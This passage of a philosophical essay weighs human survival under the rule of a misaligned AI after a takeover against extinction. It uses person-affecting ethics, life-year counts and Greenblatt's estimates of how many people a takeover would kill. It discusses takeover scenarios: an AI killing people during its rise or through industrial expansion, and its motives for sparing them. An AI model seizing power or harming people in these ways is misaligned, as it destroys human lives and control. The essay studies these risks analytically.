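Suppose custody gives each of eight billion people 40 more years at a quality weight of 0.9, or 288 billion typical years. After that, 130 million babies are born every year. Of these, 99% have good lives with a welfare of 60, and 1% have bad lives with a welfare of −20. The table gives totals in billions of typical years.

| Length of custody | Living people | Bad later lives | Sum on a very hard asymmetric view | Good later lives, not counted |
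|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 288 | −26 | 262 | 7,700 |
| 10,000 years | 288 | −260 | 28 | 77,000 |
| 12,000 years | 288 | −312 | −24 | 93,000 |

After about 11,000 years, the sum drops below zero and custody ranks below extinction, even though everyone alive at the takeover has gained the equivalent of 36 years and nearly everyone born later is glad to be alive. This result doesn't depend on AI rule, because if one person in a hundred had a bad life, any way of keeping humanity going for long enough would rank below extinction, including human control.

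Parfit thinks the asymmetry could not be true. If it is bad for Sam to be given a life with 50 years of suffering, although never existing would not have been better for him, then a happy life should be able to be good for someone in the same way. Pummer replies that the two cases differ in whether anyone has a complaint. If someone creates Zeke, who suffers for 60 years, Zeke has a complaint, but if no one creates Eve, who would have been happy for 60 years, she never exists and so has no complaint.

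Pummer also draws a distinction that could soften the result in the table. Some reasons can make an act required, while others can only make it permissible. In his view, the suffering in a possible life can require us not to create it, but the happiness in it can only make creating it permissible. He thinks it permissible to create billions of very happy people on an empty planet even if one slightly miserable person must exist as a side effect. By the same reasoning, the good lives in the last row could make it permissible to let custody continue.

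But they could not make it required. If everyone's complaints simply added up, the suffering would still outweigh what the living stood to lose, so letting extinction happen would also be permissible. Pummer doubts that claims add up so simply. A view that gave priority to the largest individual losses would favour the living, who each stand to lose 36 typical years, over people whose lives come to −20. That seems to me the more promising way to avoid the reversal, although it means no longer simply adding up claims.

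### People who divide

Copying Mara's mind raised the question of whether each copy would count. Thornley turns a similar question into a dilemma. Without surgery, Anna will have a life with a welfare of 80. Surgeons could instead divide her brain and put each half into a replica of her body. Anna would then have a welfare of 70 before the operation, and the two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would each have 100 after it.

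The first step in the argument is that the operation is better for Anna than no operation. If only the left half of her brain survived, she would be connected to Lefty in every way that seems to matter in survival, and 70 followed by 100 is better than 80. It is hard to see how this gain could become a loss because the right half survives too.

If Lefty and Righty are extra, hard views forbid the operation, because the only person who counts has 70 instead of 80. But the operation is better for Anna and very good for Lefty and Righty, so views meant to be about what is good for people forbid something that is good for all three.

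Counting only one of the two would be arbitrary, since the halves could be exactly alike. Giving each of them half weight doesn't work either. Suppose Anna would have 10 before the operation, and Lefty and Righty would have 60 each after it. With half weights the total is 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, so on this rule Anna should stay whole. But if Lefty had 90 and Righty 10, the operation would be better for Anna than staying whole, since Lefty alone would bring her to 100, and 60 each is better still.

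The remaining possibility is to count both in full, but person-affecting views then face the large-number problems they were supposed to avoid. If each person with a wonderful life worth 100 could divide into 1,000 people with lives barely worth living, worth 1 each, these views would favour dividing. Or suppose humans reproduced by dividing every 70 years, and a long future would contain 10¹⁷ wonderful stretches of life. Eight billion people would then have to give up nearly everything good in their lives for a tiny increase in the chance of that future. Thornley puts the increase at eight in ten million, but his numbers give eight in a hundred million, so people would have to make the same sacrifice for a tenth of the increase.

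A defender can say that these sacrifices are less troubling because the benefits go to the people who make them, or at least to people connected to them in every way that matters. Thornley admits he has no further argument about the sacrifice case, only a different reaction to it, but he does have a reply for cases with two people. If resources could either relieve Ben's suffering or split a happy Anna into two happy people, counting both resulting people could favour the split. Ben would then go on suffering while the benefits went to Anna, so the defence would not apply to him.

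The dilemma weakens one of the main reasons for holding a person-affecting view, but it changes little in the calculation for a takeover that leaves survivors undivided. Nobody can yet divide a person, and Mara would still lose the rest of her life in an extinction.

### People who take each other's place

Thornley (2024) gives a separate argument in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* that doesn't rely on science fiction. It begins with a choice on which narrow and wide views disagree, between creating Amy with a welfare of 1 and creating Bobby with a welfare of 100. Only narrow views permit creating Amy.

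For narrow views, the trouble comes from a third option, which is to create both Amy and Bobby at 10. There are three things a narrow view might then say, and each is awkward:

- Creating Amy alone at 1 is still permissible. But creating both is better for Amy, gives Bobby a good life too, and is perfectly equal.
- Creating both is permissible. But compared with creating Bobby alone, this costs Bobby 90 in order to give Amy a mediocre life.
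- Only creating Bobby alone is permissible. Then adding an option that it would be wrong to choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before. This is Morgenbesser's pie again.

Wide views avoid all three but have trouble with choices made in stages. Suppose pulling a left lever creates Amy at 1, and pulling a right lever prevents Bobby from existing at 100. If someone ties the levers together, the only options are to pull both or neither, and wide views say that pulling both is wrong. Now untie them, so that the left lever comes first and the right lever later. Thornley makes three assumptions:

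1. Whether it is wrong to pull both levers doesn't depend on whether they are tied together.
2. It isn't wrong to pull the first lever, which only creates Amy with a good life.
3. Whether it is wrong to pull the second lever doesn't depend on what happened to the first.

The first two assumptions imply that it is wrong to pull the second lever after pulling the first. Given that, the third implies that it is wrong to pull the second lever whether or not the first was pulled. But leaving the second lever alone means creating Bobby, so we are required to create a happy person, which person-affecting views deny.

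The first assumption is probably the easiest to reject. Tying the levers together removes the options of creating both children or neither, so the two situations are different. Someone who can see both levers from the start should rule out ending up with Amy alone, because Bobby alone is still possible. Once Amy exists, Bobby alone is no longer possible, and declining to create him becomes permissible. The drawback is that people who didn't foresee the second lever are permitted to reach an outcome in two steps that they would not have been permitted to choose in one.

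Meacham defends a wide view in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*. It is meant to solve cases like Clare's without implying that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. Pummer stays closer to a narrow view and looks at what the lives contain. Suppose Amy and Bobby would each have 60 years of happiness, but Amy would also have six months of suffering. Her suffering is a reason against creating her, and her happiness cannot justify that suffering when Bobby would be just as happy without it. On this view, it is wrong to create Amy if Bobby could be created instead, but permissible if the alternative is creating nobody. This handles many realistic cases, since worse lives usually contain more suffering. But it gives no such reason against creating Amy if her life would merely be shorter or less happy than Bobby's,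 for example if she would have 40 happy years and he would have 60.

### Giving later people some weight

Many of these objections no longer apply on a hybrid view, on which there are strong reasons to help people who already exist and weaker reasons to create good lives. Saving Mara would take priority over conceiving a child who would have as many good years, but custody without children would still be worse than custody with them. Parfit describes a related Two-Tier View, on which harmful effects on future people matter less if they are not worse for anyone. He rejects it because he thinks it makes no moral difference whether such effects are worse for anyone.

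A hybrid view may end up further from presentism than it looks. In the example of 12,000 years of custody, the good later lives came to 93 trillion typical years and the living people's gains to 288 billion. If a good later life had one percent of the weight of an existing person's, the later lives would still count for about three times as much as the living people's gains. For existing people to count for more in total, a hybrid view would have to set the weight below roughly 0.3 percent or limit the total value of later lives.

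Another defence is to limit what the counting rules are used for. A person can use presentism or necessitarianism to work out what is best for existing people and leave open what else matters. They might add a few minimal duties to possible people, such as not creating someone miserable when it would be easy to avoid. The rule would still give little guidance about Clare's children, but that is no objection if it was never meant to cover them. Bostrom similarly treats his person-affecting stance as one part of a larger view. But someone who takes this line can no longer say that nothing is lost when humanity ends, only that the rule does not measure it.

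Almost none of these objections casts doubt on the claim that eight billion deaths would be a great loss. Parfit's wide principle, total utilitarianism and hybrid views all count the years that Mara would lose. The main exception is the asymmetric view, on which enough misery among later people could outweigh the deaths. Total utilitarianism, however, would allow equally happy new people to make up for the dead.

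The claim that nothing else would be lost faces much more serious problems. Parfit's thousand-year lives and Francis's three populations are direct objections to it, and Wilkinson's proofs and the non-identity dilemma make it hard to defend. The years that existing people would gain from custody are therefore best treated as one part of its value. The lives of people born later could add to that value if they were good, or reduce it if they were bad.

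## How many people and years of life custody would spare

When extinction is one of the options, everyone alive at the time of the choice counts under both person-affecting views. How much life custody would spare depends on how many years these people have left and how many of them would survive the takeover. Population tables give the remaining years to within about 15 percent. Estimates of how many would survive are based mostly on one researcher's guesses, which many of his readers dispute.

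### Three rough estimates

In 2003, Bostrom wrote that sudden extinction would cut an average of "say, 40 years" from each of about six billion lives, or 240 billion life-years in total. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Gregory Lewis subtracted a mean age of 38 from a worldwide life expectancy of 70.5. This left 32.5 years for each of 7.6 billion people, or 247 billion life-years, which he used to estimate the cost of each life-year saved. Bostrom's 2026 figure is also 40 years, from a similar subtraction that uses the median age instead of the mean. For the 8.3 billion people alive in 2026, that comes to 332 billion life-years.

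Subtracting average age from life expectancy at birth underestimates how many years people have left. Suppose ten babies are born, one dies within days, and the other nine live to 80. Life expectancy at birth is 72, so subtraction gives a 40-year-old 32 more years. She actually has 40, because the baby who died lowered the average at birth but is not among the 40-year-olds.

The error is most obvious at high ages. GeoRank, a statistics site that uses the UN's life tables, puts world life expectancy at birth at 73.8 years in 2026. Subtracting 80 from that leaves an 80-year-old with about minus six years, but people that age live another 8.5 years on average, according to the same tables. At Mara's age of 33, the average person has 45 years left and the average woman nearly 48, so the 40 years used for her so far were a little low.

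Lewis's figure also relies on a mean age of 38, which was too high. The UN's age data for 2026 imply a mean of about 34, and the world was younger in 2018. Bostrom's method is closer to the truth, partly by luck. It uses the median age, which is 31, about three years below the mean, and this cancels more than half of the error from subtraction.

### The count by age

A better method is to multiply the number of people of each age by the average number of years they have left, then add up the results. Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* gives the UN's projected numbers for July 2026 in five-year age groups. For example, there are 605 million people aged 35 to 39. According to GeoRank's table, the average person at the middle of that range, 37.5, has 41.15 years left, so the group has 24.9 billion life-years ahead of it. The table below gives the results for all the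 groups, merged into ten-year bands.

| Age in July 2026 | People (millions) | Average years left | Life-years (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 1,310 | 71.3 | 93.4 |
| 10–19 | 1,356 | 62.0 | 84.1 |
| 20–29 | 1,234 | 52.7 | 65.0 |
| 30–39 | 1,200 | 43.4 | 52.1 |
| 40–49 | 1,045 | 34.5 | 36.0 |
| 50–59 | 895 | 25.8 | 23.1 |
| 60–69 | 675 | 18.2 | 12.3 |
| 70–79 | 411 | 11.7 | 4.8 |
| 80 and over | 174 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
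| **Everyone** | **8,301** | **44.8** | **372** |

People alive today have about 372 billion years of life left, an average of 44.8 each. That is 12 percent more than Bostrom's round figure of 40 years each would give. It is also about 50 percent more than Lewis's total, partly because there are now 700 million more people. On average, people alive today can expect to die at about 79, more than five years later than life expectancy at birth suggests.

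People under 20 are 32 percent of the population but have 48 percent of these life-years, while people aged 60 and over are 15 percent of the population and have 5 percent. Some accounts of death give less weight to an infant's loss than to an adult's. Leaving out everyone under five would lower the total to 325 billion life-years.

The calculation is biased because it applies one world average to everybody of the same age. Children are disproportionately African, and life expectancy at birth in Africa is 64.8 years according to GeoRank, nine years below the world figure. If each of Africa's 1.58 billion people had nine fewer years left than the table assumes, the total would drop by 14 billion years, or about 4 percent. Longer lives elsewhere might offset some of that.

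People would spend some of these years in ill health. GeoRank reports a World Health Organization estimate of 62 healthy years for a newborn, about 12 fewer than life expectancy. Most of this gap needs no further deduction, because a quality weight of 1 stands for a typical present year, which already includes the usual amount of illness. A small deduction may be needed because people will be older in their remaining years than they are now. Lewis points out that ill health would halve the value of the years saved only if everyone who lived on had a disability about as severe as major depression or blindness.

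### Falling death rates and an ageing world

The 372 billion figure is based on death rates staying as they are. A life table for 2026 applies that year's death rates to every later age, so a girl who is eight now is assumed to face the death rates of today's 80-year-olds when she turns 80 in 2098. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* (2017) calls this measure period life expectancy. Cohort life expectancy, the average number of years that people born in a given year actually live, has usually been higher because death rates have fallen over modern history. In Japan, for instance, period life expectancy at birth rose from 82.3 years in 2005 to 84.6 in 2019, so Japanese babies born in 2005 will probably live longer than 82.3 years on average.

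Live Forever Club's *Global life expectancy on the rise* (2024) reports that the UN expects world life expectancy at birth to go from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 by 2054. That is a gain of 0.137 years per calendar year. A simple model can turn this into extra years for people already alive. Suppose deaths at every age come *r* years later for each calendar year that passes. Someone with *T* years left at today's death rates gains *r* × *T* while living those years, then a little more during the extra time, and so on. The total comes to

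***T* / (1 − *r*)**

With *r* at 0.137, the 45 years that people of Mara's age have left become 52 or 53, and the world total becomes 431 billion.

That is probably too high, since part of the projected gain will come from saving babies and small children, which doesn't lengthen the lives of people who are already adults. Deaths before the age of five currently take about 2.6 years off life expectancy at birth. If half of those deaths were prevented by 2054, they would account for 1.3 of the 4.1 years gained, and *r* for everyone else would be about 0.093. The total would then be 410 billion. Expected improvements therefore add about 10 to 16 percent, provided the trend continues well past 2054. Drugs that slowed or reversed ageing could add far more.

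A later takeover would find an older population. Lewis expected this to lower the years at stake per person, but the effect is weaker than it sounds. In *Average remaining lifetimes can increase as human populations age*, Sanderson and Scherbov (2005) measure a population's youth by the years its people have left as well as the years they have lived. One of their indicators is remaining life expectancy at the median age, which half the population can expect to exceed and half can expect to fall short of. For the world in 2026 it is about 47 years.

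In Germany, the median age rose from 34.5 to 39.9 between 1960 and 2000, but remaining life expectancy at the median age also rose slightly, from 38.9 years to 39.2, because people were living longer. When a population ages very fast, remaining life expectancy at the median age can fall even though people live longer. For Japan, Sanderson and Scherbov forecast that between 2000 and 2040 the median age would rise from 41.3 to 55.0 and remaining life expectancy at the median age would fall from 41.1 years to 35.0.

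Someone who counts only the people alive today should still expect the stakes to shrink over time, because those people use up about eight billion life-years each year. Suppose again that the choice comes in December 2026 and the takeover ten years later. At current death rates, 7.7 billion of the people alive in 2026 would still be alive in 2036, with about 292 billion life-years left, or 38 each. Children born in between would have about 91 billion more. Presentism leaves out these children, who would be only 15 percent of the people facing the takeover but would have nearly a quarter of the life-years. The total for everyone alive in 2036 would be about 383 billion life-years, slightly more than in 2026.

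### Compared with ordinary deaths

About 170,000 people die every day according to Bostrom, which is about 62 million a year. At that rate, it would take 134 years for as many people to die as are alive now.

Counting deaths understates the difference, because most people who die in an ordinary year are older than the average living person, so they lose fewer years. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, from the Global Burden of Disease study, estimates that people worldwide lost 1.81 billion years of life to early death in 2023. That is about 29 years per death, compared with 45 in an extinction. An extinction would take 372 billion years of life in total, about 206 times the 2023 loss.

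The two figures use different life expectancies. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* multiplies the deaths at each age by a standard life expectancy for that age. By this measure, a woman who dies at 50 in Chad loses as many years as one who dies at 50 in Japan, although the woman in Chad probably had fewer years left. If the standard gave the average living person ten years more than the UN's tables do, using it for extinction as well would raise the 206 years to about 250.

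Bostrom judged in 2003 that cutting short every existing life would be "in the same big ballpark as other ongoing human tragedies" such as poverty, hunger and disease. That seems too mild for an actual extinction, which would take more than a hundred times as many life-years as any year of disease. The comparison is more reasonable for a risk of extinction, since a 0.5 percent chance means an average loss of about as many life-years as all the early deaths in a year.

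### How many people would live through the takeover

Custody would spare all 372 billion life-years only if nobody died in the takeover or its aftermath. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on fatalities, puts the chance of human extinction, given a takeover by misaligned AI, at about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average. These estimates imply that a takeover would kill about half of everyone alive in expectation (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51).

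Greenblatt defines death broadly, to include changing people without their informed consent so drastically that they would consider it as bad as dying or would effectively become someone else. If an AI rewired Mara's brain to make her adore it, he would count her as dead. He would also count her as dead if the AI scanned her brain and kept only the digital copy, unless she would accept this on reflection.

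Greenblatt adds up deaths from three sources: the takeover itself, the AI's industrial expansion afterwards, and any wish the AI has for people to die. The second column of the table shows his estimate of the chance that each source causes extinction. The third column, derived from his other figures, shows how many people each source would kill if humanity survives.

| Source of death | Chance of extinction | Share killed if humanity survives |
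|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | about 16% |
| The takeover itself | 5% | about 21% |
| An AI that wants people dead | 4% | about 3% |
| **Greenblatt's combined guess** | **25%** | **35%** |

The 16 percent, for example, comes from his guess that expansion would kill 30 percent of people on average. Extinctions account for 15 points of that, and the rest, about 14 points after rounding, is spread over the 85 percent of cases without extinction. If the three sources are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or 64 percent, very close to the 65 percent his combined guess implies. The three chances of extinction combine to 22 or 23 percent, so his 25 percent is rounded up slightly.

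The 65 percent figure is the relevant one for comparing custody with extinction. Greenblatt expects half of people to die overall, but that estimate includes the cases in which everybody dies, which belong on the extinction side of the comparison. If 65 percent survive, custody spares 5.4 billion people and about 242 billion life-years, or 29 years for each person alive at the takeover. By coincidence, this is nearly the same as the totals from 2003 and 2018, which are based on everyone being saved.

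The 65 percent of people who survive would not necessarily have 65 percent of humanity's remaining life-years. Custody would spare about 305 billion life-years if the dead were the oldest 35 percent of humanity, but only about 180 billion if they were the youngest 35 percent. Nobody knows which figure is closer. Frail old people and small children would both be likely victims of any breakdown in food or medical care, and the countries least able to cope tend to have the youngest populations.

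The average also covers a wide range of outcomes. In some of Greenblatt's cases humanity survives but most people die, and in others almost nobody dies. A person deciding how much to fear a takeover may care about that range, but it doesn't affect a calculation that only adds up years.

### Whether the AI would care enough

Greenblatt guesses that extinction is less likely than survival because a powerful AI would have to give up very little to keep people alive. He thinks an AI with no reason to keep them alive would kill everyone, most likely as a by-product of its industrial growth. But moving people into shelters would probably delay that growth by less than a month, which he estimates would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping people only as digital minds might take closer to a trillionth.

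He gives an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least this much motivation to keep people alive. He then allows a 20 percent chance that the motivation makes no difference, because the AI is too impatient to wait a month, because rival AIs are racing each other, or because the AI never acts on such a small priority. That leaves a 68 percent chance that the motivation keeps people alive. He raises this figure slightly because he sees perhaps a 30 percent chance that the AI cares much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of its resources. He therefore estimates a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity.

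The motivation could come from the AI's own preferences or from trade. Aliens that the AI expects to meet might reward it for having kept humans alive. More speculatively, it might trade with beings it can never contact, if each side can predict what the other would do in return, which philosophers call acausal trade. In Redwood Research's comment thread, Greenblatt gave about a 35 percent chance that the AI would care enough by itself. He gave a 75 percent chance that trade would provide the incentive, if the AI cares about such trades and nobody offers more for something else. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one would be enough is 84 percent, close to his original 85. But he agrees that they are correlated, and the trade figure is conditional, so the combined chance should be lower.

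Several readers object that an AI that cares slightly about people would not necessarily spend even a small share of its resources on them. One gives the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. She buys only peaches, rather than filling one percent of her basket with apples. Similarly, if saving the Earth means giving up a galaxy, the AI may like humans and still prefer the galaxy, even when that galaxy is only a billionth of what it could have.

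Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a billionth of what it has, however much that could buy. He concedes that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no use for humans, but he says people are not like that. He argues that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The objector agrees that this describes people but doubts that it describes AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for what it does.

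Another reader calculates that keeping one person alive for one second would make an AI forgo as much computing as all the world's present computers could do in about three billion years. He allows 8,000 kilograms of matter per human and uses a theoretical estimate of how much computing that matter could do. Greenblatt responds by asking whether, if we met aliens who wanted to go on living on their own planet, we would do something to them that they considered as bad as death because we had a better use for the matter. He thinks an AI might plausibly respect the wishes of beings who already exist, as many humans would.

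His critics find this too hopeful. One thinks that many humans would intervene by force against an alien society whose customs horrified them. Another says that respect for existing beings is a very small part of the range of things an AI could want, and that anyone who could reliably instill it would have solved most of the problem of making AI safe. Greenblatt points out that humans acquired some of this respect anyway, and the critic responds that humans are a single example.

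A reader on Redwood Research's blog makes a similar point and puts the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. He argues that if developers had managed to make an AI care about actual people, they would probably have prevented the takeover too. He thinks a half-successful attempt would more likely produce an AI that is satisfied by crude simulated humans praising its work. This is a serious objection to Greenblatt's 35 percent. It is weaker against the trade argument, which doesn't require the AI to care about people, and the reader attributes most of his own 10 to 15 percent to trade with aliens.

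With trade, buyers might want something other than people living freely. One commenter imagines aliens who would pay more for a frozen copy of humanity in its original state, or for an interesting zoo. He thinks trade has at most a 50 percent chance of saving people from something like death. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people that was nearly as bad for them as killing them. He would count a copy that the AI never runs as a death, but he thinks running one takes so few resources that any motive at all would be enough.

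Later in the same thread, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from about 25 percent to perhaps 35 percent, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25 percent. If the extinction estimate refers to expansion alone, as his earlier 15 percent did, the overall chance of extinction rises to about 32 percent. The share of people who survive in the remaining cases falls slightly, from 64 percent to about 62 percent, assuming expansion still kills 14 percent of people in cases short of extinction.

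Most of the argument over whether an AI would care about people is therefore about how likely custody is, and less about how much it would spare. If the blog reader is right, most takeovers end in extinction, but in the rest the AI must have some reason to keep people alive, and billions might survive. The two questions overlap when an AI cares a great deal. Greenblatt thinks strong concern could prevent many deaths during the takeover itself, but very slight concern probably could not.

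### Deaths in the takeover itself

The takeover itself is the largest part of Greenblatt's 35 percent and the part he can estimate least precisely. He says it could kill most people or almost no one. A less powerful AI would have more reason to kill, because people could still threaten it, and failed attempts by other AIs could kill more people. But an AI might need human allies for a while, and killing people could provoke a stronger response when it might otherwise have gained power gradually.

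Greenblatt takes some comfort from the fact that human coups typically kill a small fraction of a country's people. His commenters reply that coup leaders need subjects to rule and willing trading partners, whereas an AI with its own machines needs neither. He answers that some rulers get their income from minerals and need very few of their citizens, yet avoiding bloodshed is often still their best strategy. He also asks how much an AI would gain from killing 90 percent of people instead of 30. That question seems more useful than the comparison with coups, because an AI that has already won gains little from further deaths, and one that has not yet won may take a large risk by starting to kill.

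The table shows how much depends on this one guess. It keeps Greenblatt's figures for the other two sources of death and assumes that people of all ages are equally likely to die.

| Share killed in the takeover itself | Share who survive everything | People spared | Life-years spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 6.8 billion | 303 billion |
| 21% (Greenblatt) | 64% | 5.3 billion | 239 billion |
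| 42% | 47% | 3.9 billion | 176 billion |
| 80% | 16% | 1.4 billion | 61 billion |

The life-years here are based on today's death rates. If the expected improvements in those rates continued under custody, they would add 10 to 16 percent to every row. Even in the last row, custody spares as many life-years as the world would lose to early death in about 34 years at the current rate.

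## How long people would live under custody, and what the extra years are worth

The estimate that extinction would take 372 billion life-years is based on people ageing and dying much as they do now. An AI able to take over the world could probably also cure most diseases, and might be able to stop ageing. If it shared those treatments, the years people gained could far outnumber all the years counted so far. If it withheld them, and people would have had them under human control, then custody would be worth only a small fraction as much as human control, however comfortable life in custody was.

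### A life of 1,400 years

Bostrom assumes that medicine developed with superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Between 0.05 and 0.08 percent of such people die each year, mostly from external causes. When the risk is the same every year, the average remaining life in years is one divided by the annual risk, so a risk of 0.07 percent gives about 1,400 years.

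Lifespans would vary widely around that average. About 3 percent of people would die in the first 40 years and half within 970 years, but one in ten would live more than 3,200 years.

The figure depends heavily on whose death rate is used. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, use the 2019 rate for Americans aged 30 to 31, 0.13 percent a year, and get 770 years. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence could also prevent infections, accidents and suicides, and people might one day keep backup copies of their minds. When readers objected that his number was arbitrary, he agreed that it was, somewhat, and said he had chosen it to illustrate a point.

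Gustafsson and Kosonen note that their estimate leaves out wars and global catastrophes. People in custody would also face the risk that the AI changed its mind about keeping them. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds that for someone with purely selfish preferences, the risk of human extinction has the same effect on impatience as the person's own risk of dying, so the two risks can be added. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that the AI killed everyone, the average life would be 1 / (0.0007 + 0.01), or about 93 years instead of 1,400. Even a 0.1 percent chance would reduce it to about 580. People in custody would therefore live 1,400 years on average only if the AI remained willing to keep them alive for thousands of years.

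### Who has the medicine

To isolate the effect of lifespan on the custody ratio, suppose for now that everyone survives the takeover and that a year is equally good under custody and human control. With Bostrom's round figure of 40 years for an ordinary remaining life, there are four cases:

- **Nobody has the medicine.** People live 40 more years under custody or human control, so the ratio is 1.
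- **Only humans in control have it.** The ratio is 40 / 1,400, or about 3 percent.
- **People have it under both.** The ratio is 1 again.
- **Only people in custody have it.** This could happen if human control meant never building advanced AI. The ratio is 1,400 / 40, or 35, and custody comes out ahead unless a year in it is less than about 3 percent as good as a typical year today.

In the second case, Mara loses 97 percent of what human control would give her, although she lives exactly as long as she expected to before the takeover. The split is just as uneven in the fourth case, but there custody provides the larger share.

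It is unclear which case is most likely. The blog post *full speed ahead*, which questions Bostrom's focus on people alive today, agrees that the prospects for radical life extension look excellent if people build an aligned superintelligence. A misaligned one would presumably be just as good at medicine. It would save little by withholding treatment, since keeping people alive at all would probably take far more resources than curing them.

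But an AI that wants humans to exist does not necessarily want them to live for centuries. It might want to preserve them as they were when it found them, or it might have agreed only not to kill them. It might also ration either births or treatment to limit population growth. With 132 million births a year and almost no deaths, the population would double in less than 70 years.

If *p* is the chance that the AI shares its medicine, people in custody would live 40 + 1,360*p* more years on average. A 10 percent chance gives 176 years, 136 of which come from the possibility of getting the medicine. If people were certain to have the medicine under human control, the expected years under custody would be 13 percent of the expected years under human control. With a 50 percent chance that the AI shares, this custody ratio would be 51 percent. Unless the chances are very small, the ratio is therefore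 close to the chance that the AI would share the medicine divided by the chance that people would have it under human control.

That second chance could be well below 100 percent, even with advanced AI. One of Bostrom's readers objects that elites might keep life extension for themselves, and imagines only the world's 3,000 billionaires living for 1,400 years. That would raise the average human lifespan by less than five hours. If an impartial AI treated everyone, the average lifespan would be far longer under custody than under a human government that treated only the rich.

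The chance could also be above zero without advanced AI, because ordinary biotechnology might defeat ageing. Another reader complains that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is in the next few decades. He does model a sharp fall in death rates before superintelligence arrives, but doesn't say how probable it is. If the chance were 10 percent, people under human control could expect 176 years, and custody with the medicine would need a quality of about 13 percent, instead of 3 percent, to match that.

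The quality of life in custody also matters more the longer people live. At a quality weight of −0.25, a 40-year life in custody is worth −10 typical years and a 1,400-year life is worth −350. People could avoid most of that loss if the AI let them refuse treatment or end their lives. So the freedom to refuse treatment may matter as much as access to it for someone who fears that custody would be miserable.

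### Discounting later years

All these figures treat a year of Mara's life in the 31st century as worth as much as one next year. Economists often give later benefits less weight. Bostrom does this with a constant rate that stands only for caring less about what happens later, since his model already allows for the chance of dying first. With a death rate *m* and a discount rate *r*, the value of a remaining life is

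**1 / (*m* + *r*)**

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a year of life a decade from now counts for 74 percent of a year now, and one a century from now counts for 5 percent. An ordinary remaining life of 40 years has a death rate of 1/40, or 0.025 a year. Adding the discount rate gives 0.055, so that life is worth 1 / 0.055, or 18.2 years. A life of 1,400 years is worth 32.6. The shorter life is therefore worth 56 percent as much as the longer one, up from 3 percent without discounting. This 56 percent is the new ratio for custody without the medicine, and also the new break-even quality for custody with the medicine compared with human control without it.

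Discounting makes the exact length of a very long life almost irrelevant. Gustafsson and Kosonen's 770 years are worth 31.9 years at this rate, and a life that never ended would be worth 33.3. The discount rate still matters. The ratio is 39 percent at a discount rate of 1.5 percent, the lowest positive rate Bostrom uses, and 68 percent at 5 percent, the highest.

The 56 percent is probably too low even at the 3 percent discount rate, because a constant death rate is a poor description of ordinary lives. It implies that 8 percent of people alive today will live another hundred years and that many others will die young. Real deaths are concentrated in old age, so more of people's remaining years come early, when the discount is small. If we apply the 3 percent rate to the world's population by age, and assume everyone lives the average number of years left for their age group, we get about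 23 discounted years per person instead of 18.2. This raises both the ratio and the break-even quality to about 70 percent.

A more basic question is whether to discount later years at all, since not everybody does so when thinking about their own life. *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* measures time preference by asking people to choose between two orders of events, such as ten years in full health followed by ten in poor health, or the reverse. The method allows for people who value later years less than earlier ones, more, or equally.

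Philosophers including Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Derek Parfit have objected to discounting for time alone. A year that Mara enjoys in 2126 will be as real to her then as this year is now. The formula also gives an odd result for someone who does not age. After 500 good years she still faces the same death rate, so she still has 32.6 discounted years ahead of her. She would value any given century, once she reached it, about as highly as we value this one, but the calculation made in 2026 gives it almost no weight.

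A better reason for discounting is that Mara might gradually become a different person. Many philosophers think that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as remembering earlier experiences. Gustafsson and Kosonen work out what follows if these connections weaken over time. Suppose each year's self keeps a share *w* of the previous year's psychology, and the connection between distant years is the product of the links between them. After two years it is *w*², after three *w*³, and so on. For someone who never died, all future years together would be worth

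***w* + *w*² + *w*³ + … = *w* / (1 − *w*)**

If Mara kept 97 percent of herself each year, an endless life would be worth 32.3 years to her now, almost the same as with a 3 percent discount rate. If she kept 99 percent, it would be worth 99 years. Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that this discounting depends on how much of a person is left, so it is not the pure preference for earlier times that philosophers have criticised.

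Whether this discount applies depends on what matters in survival, which is disputed. If an unbroken chain of connections is enough, however weak the link between its ends, Mara has full reason to care about her life in the year 3000. If the strength of that link matters, there is a second reason to give those years less weight on a person-affecting view, since someone who shares almost nothing with Mara is close to being a new person. An AI that gave people excellent memories along with long lives would reduce the discount.

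### When each added year is worth less

Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom thinks many would still refuse if winning also paid $10,000. If every year were worth the same, they should accept, because the expected change in years is zero and they might also win the money. One explanation is that each additional year is worth less than the one before.

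Bostrom represents this with a curvature of 0.26, the middle of three values he draws from research in health economics. The value of a life of *x* years is then proportional to *x* to the power 0.74, so doubling its length multiplies its value by 1.67. Someone with this preference would accept the coin toss only with at least a 60 percent chance of winning.

With a curvature of 0.26 and no discounting, a 1,400-year life is worth 14 times as much as a 40-year life instead of 35 times, so the custody ratio for the 40-year life is 7 percent. Bostrom's other two curvatures, 0.15 and 0.35, give 5 and 10 percent. Applying the 3 percent discount first raises the ratio at a curvature of 0.26 to 65 percent.

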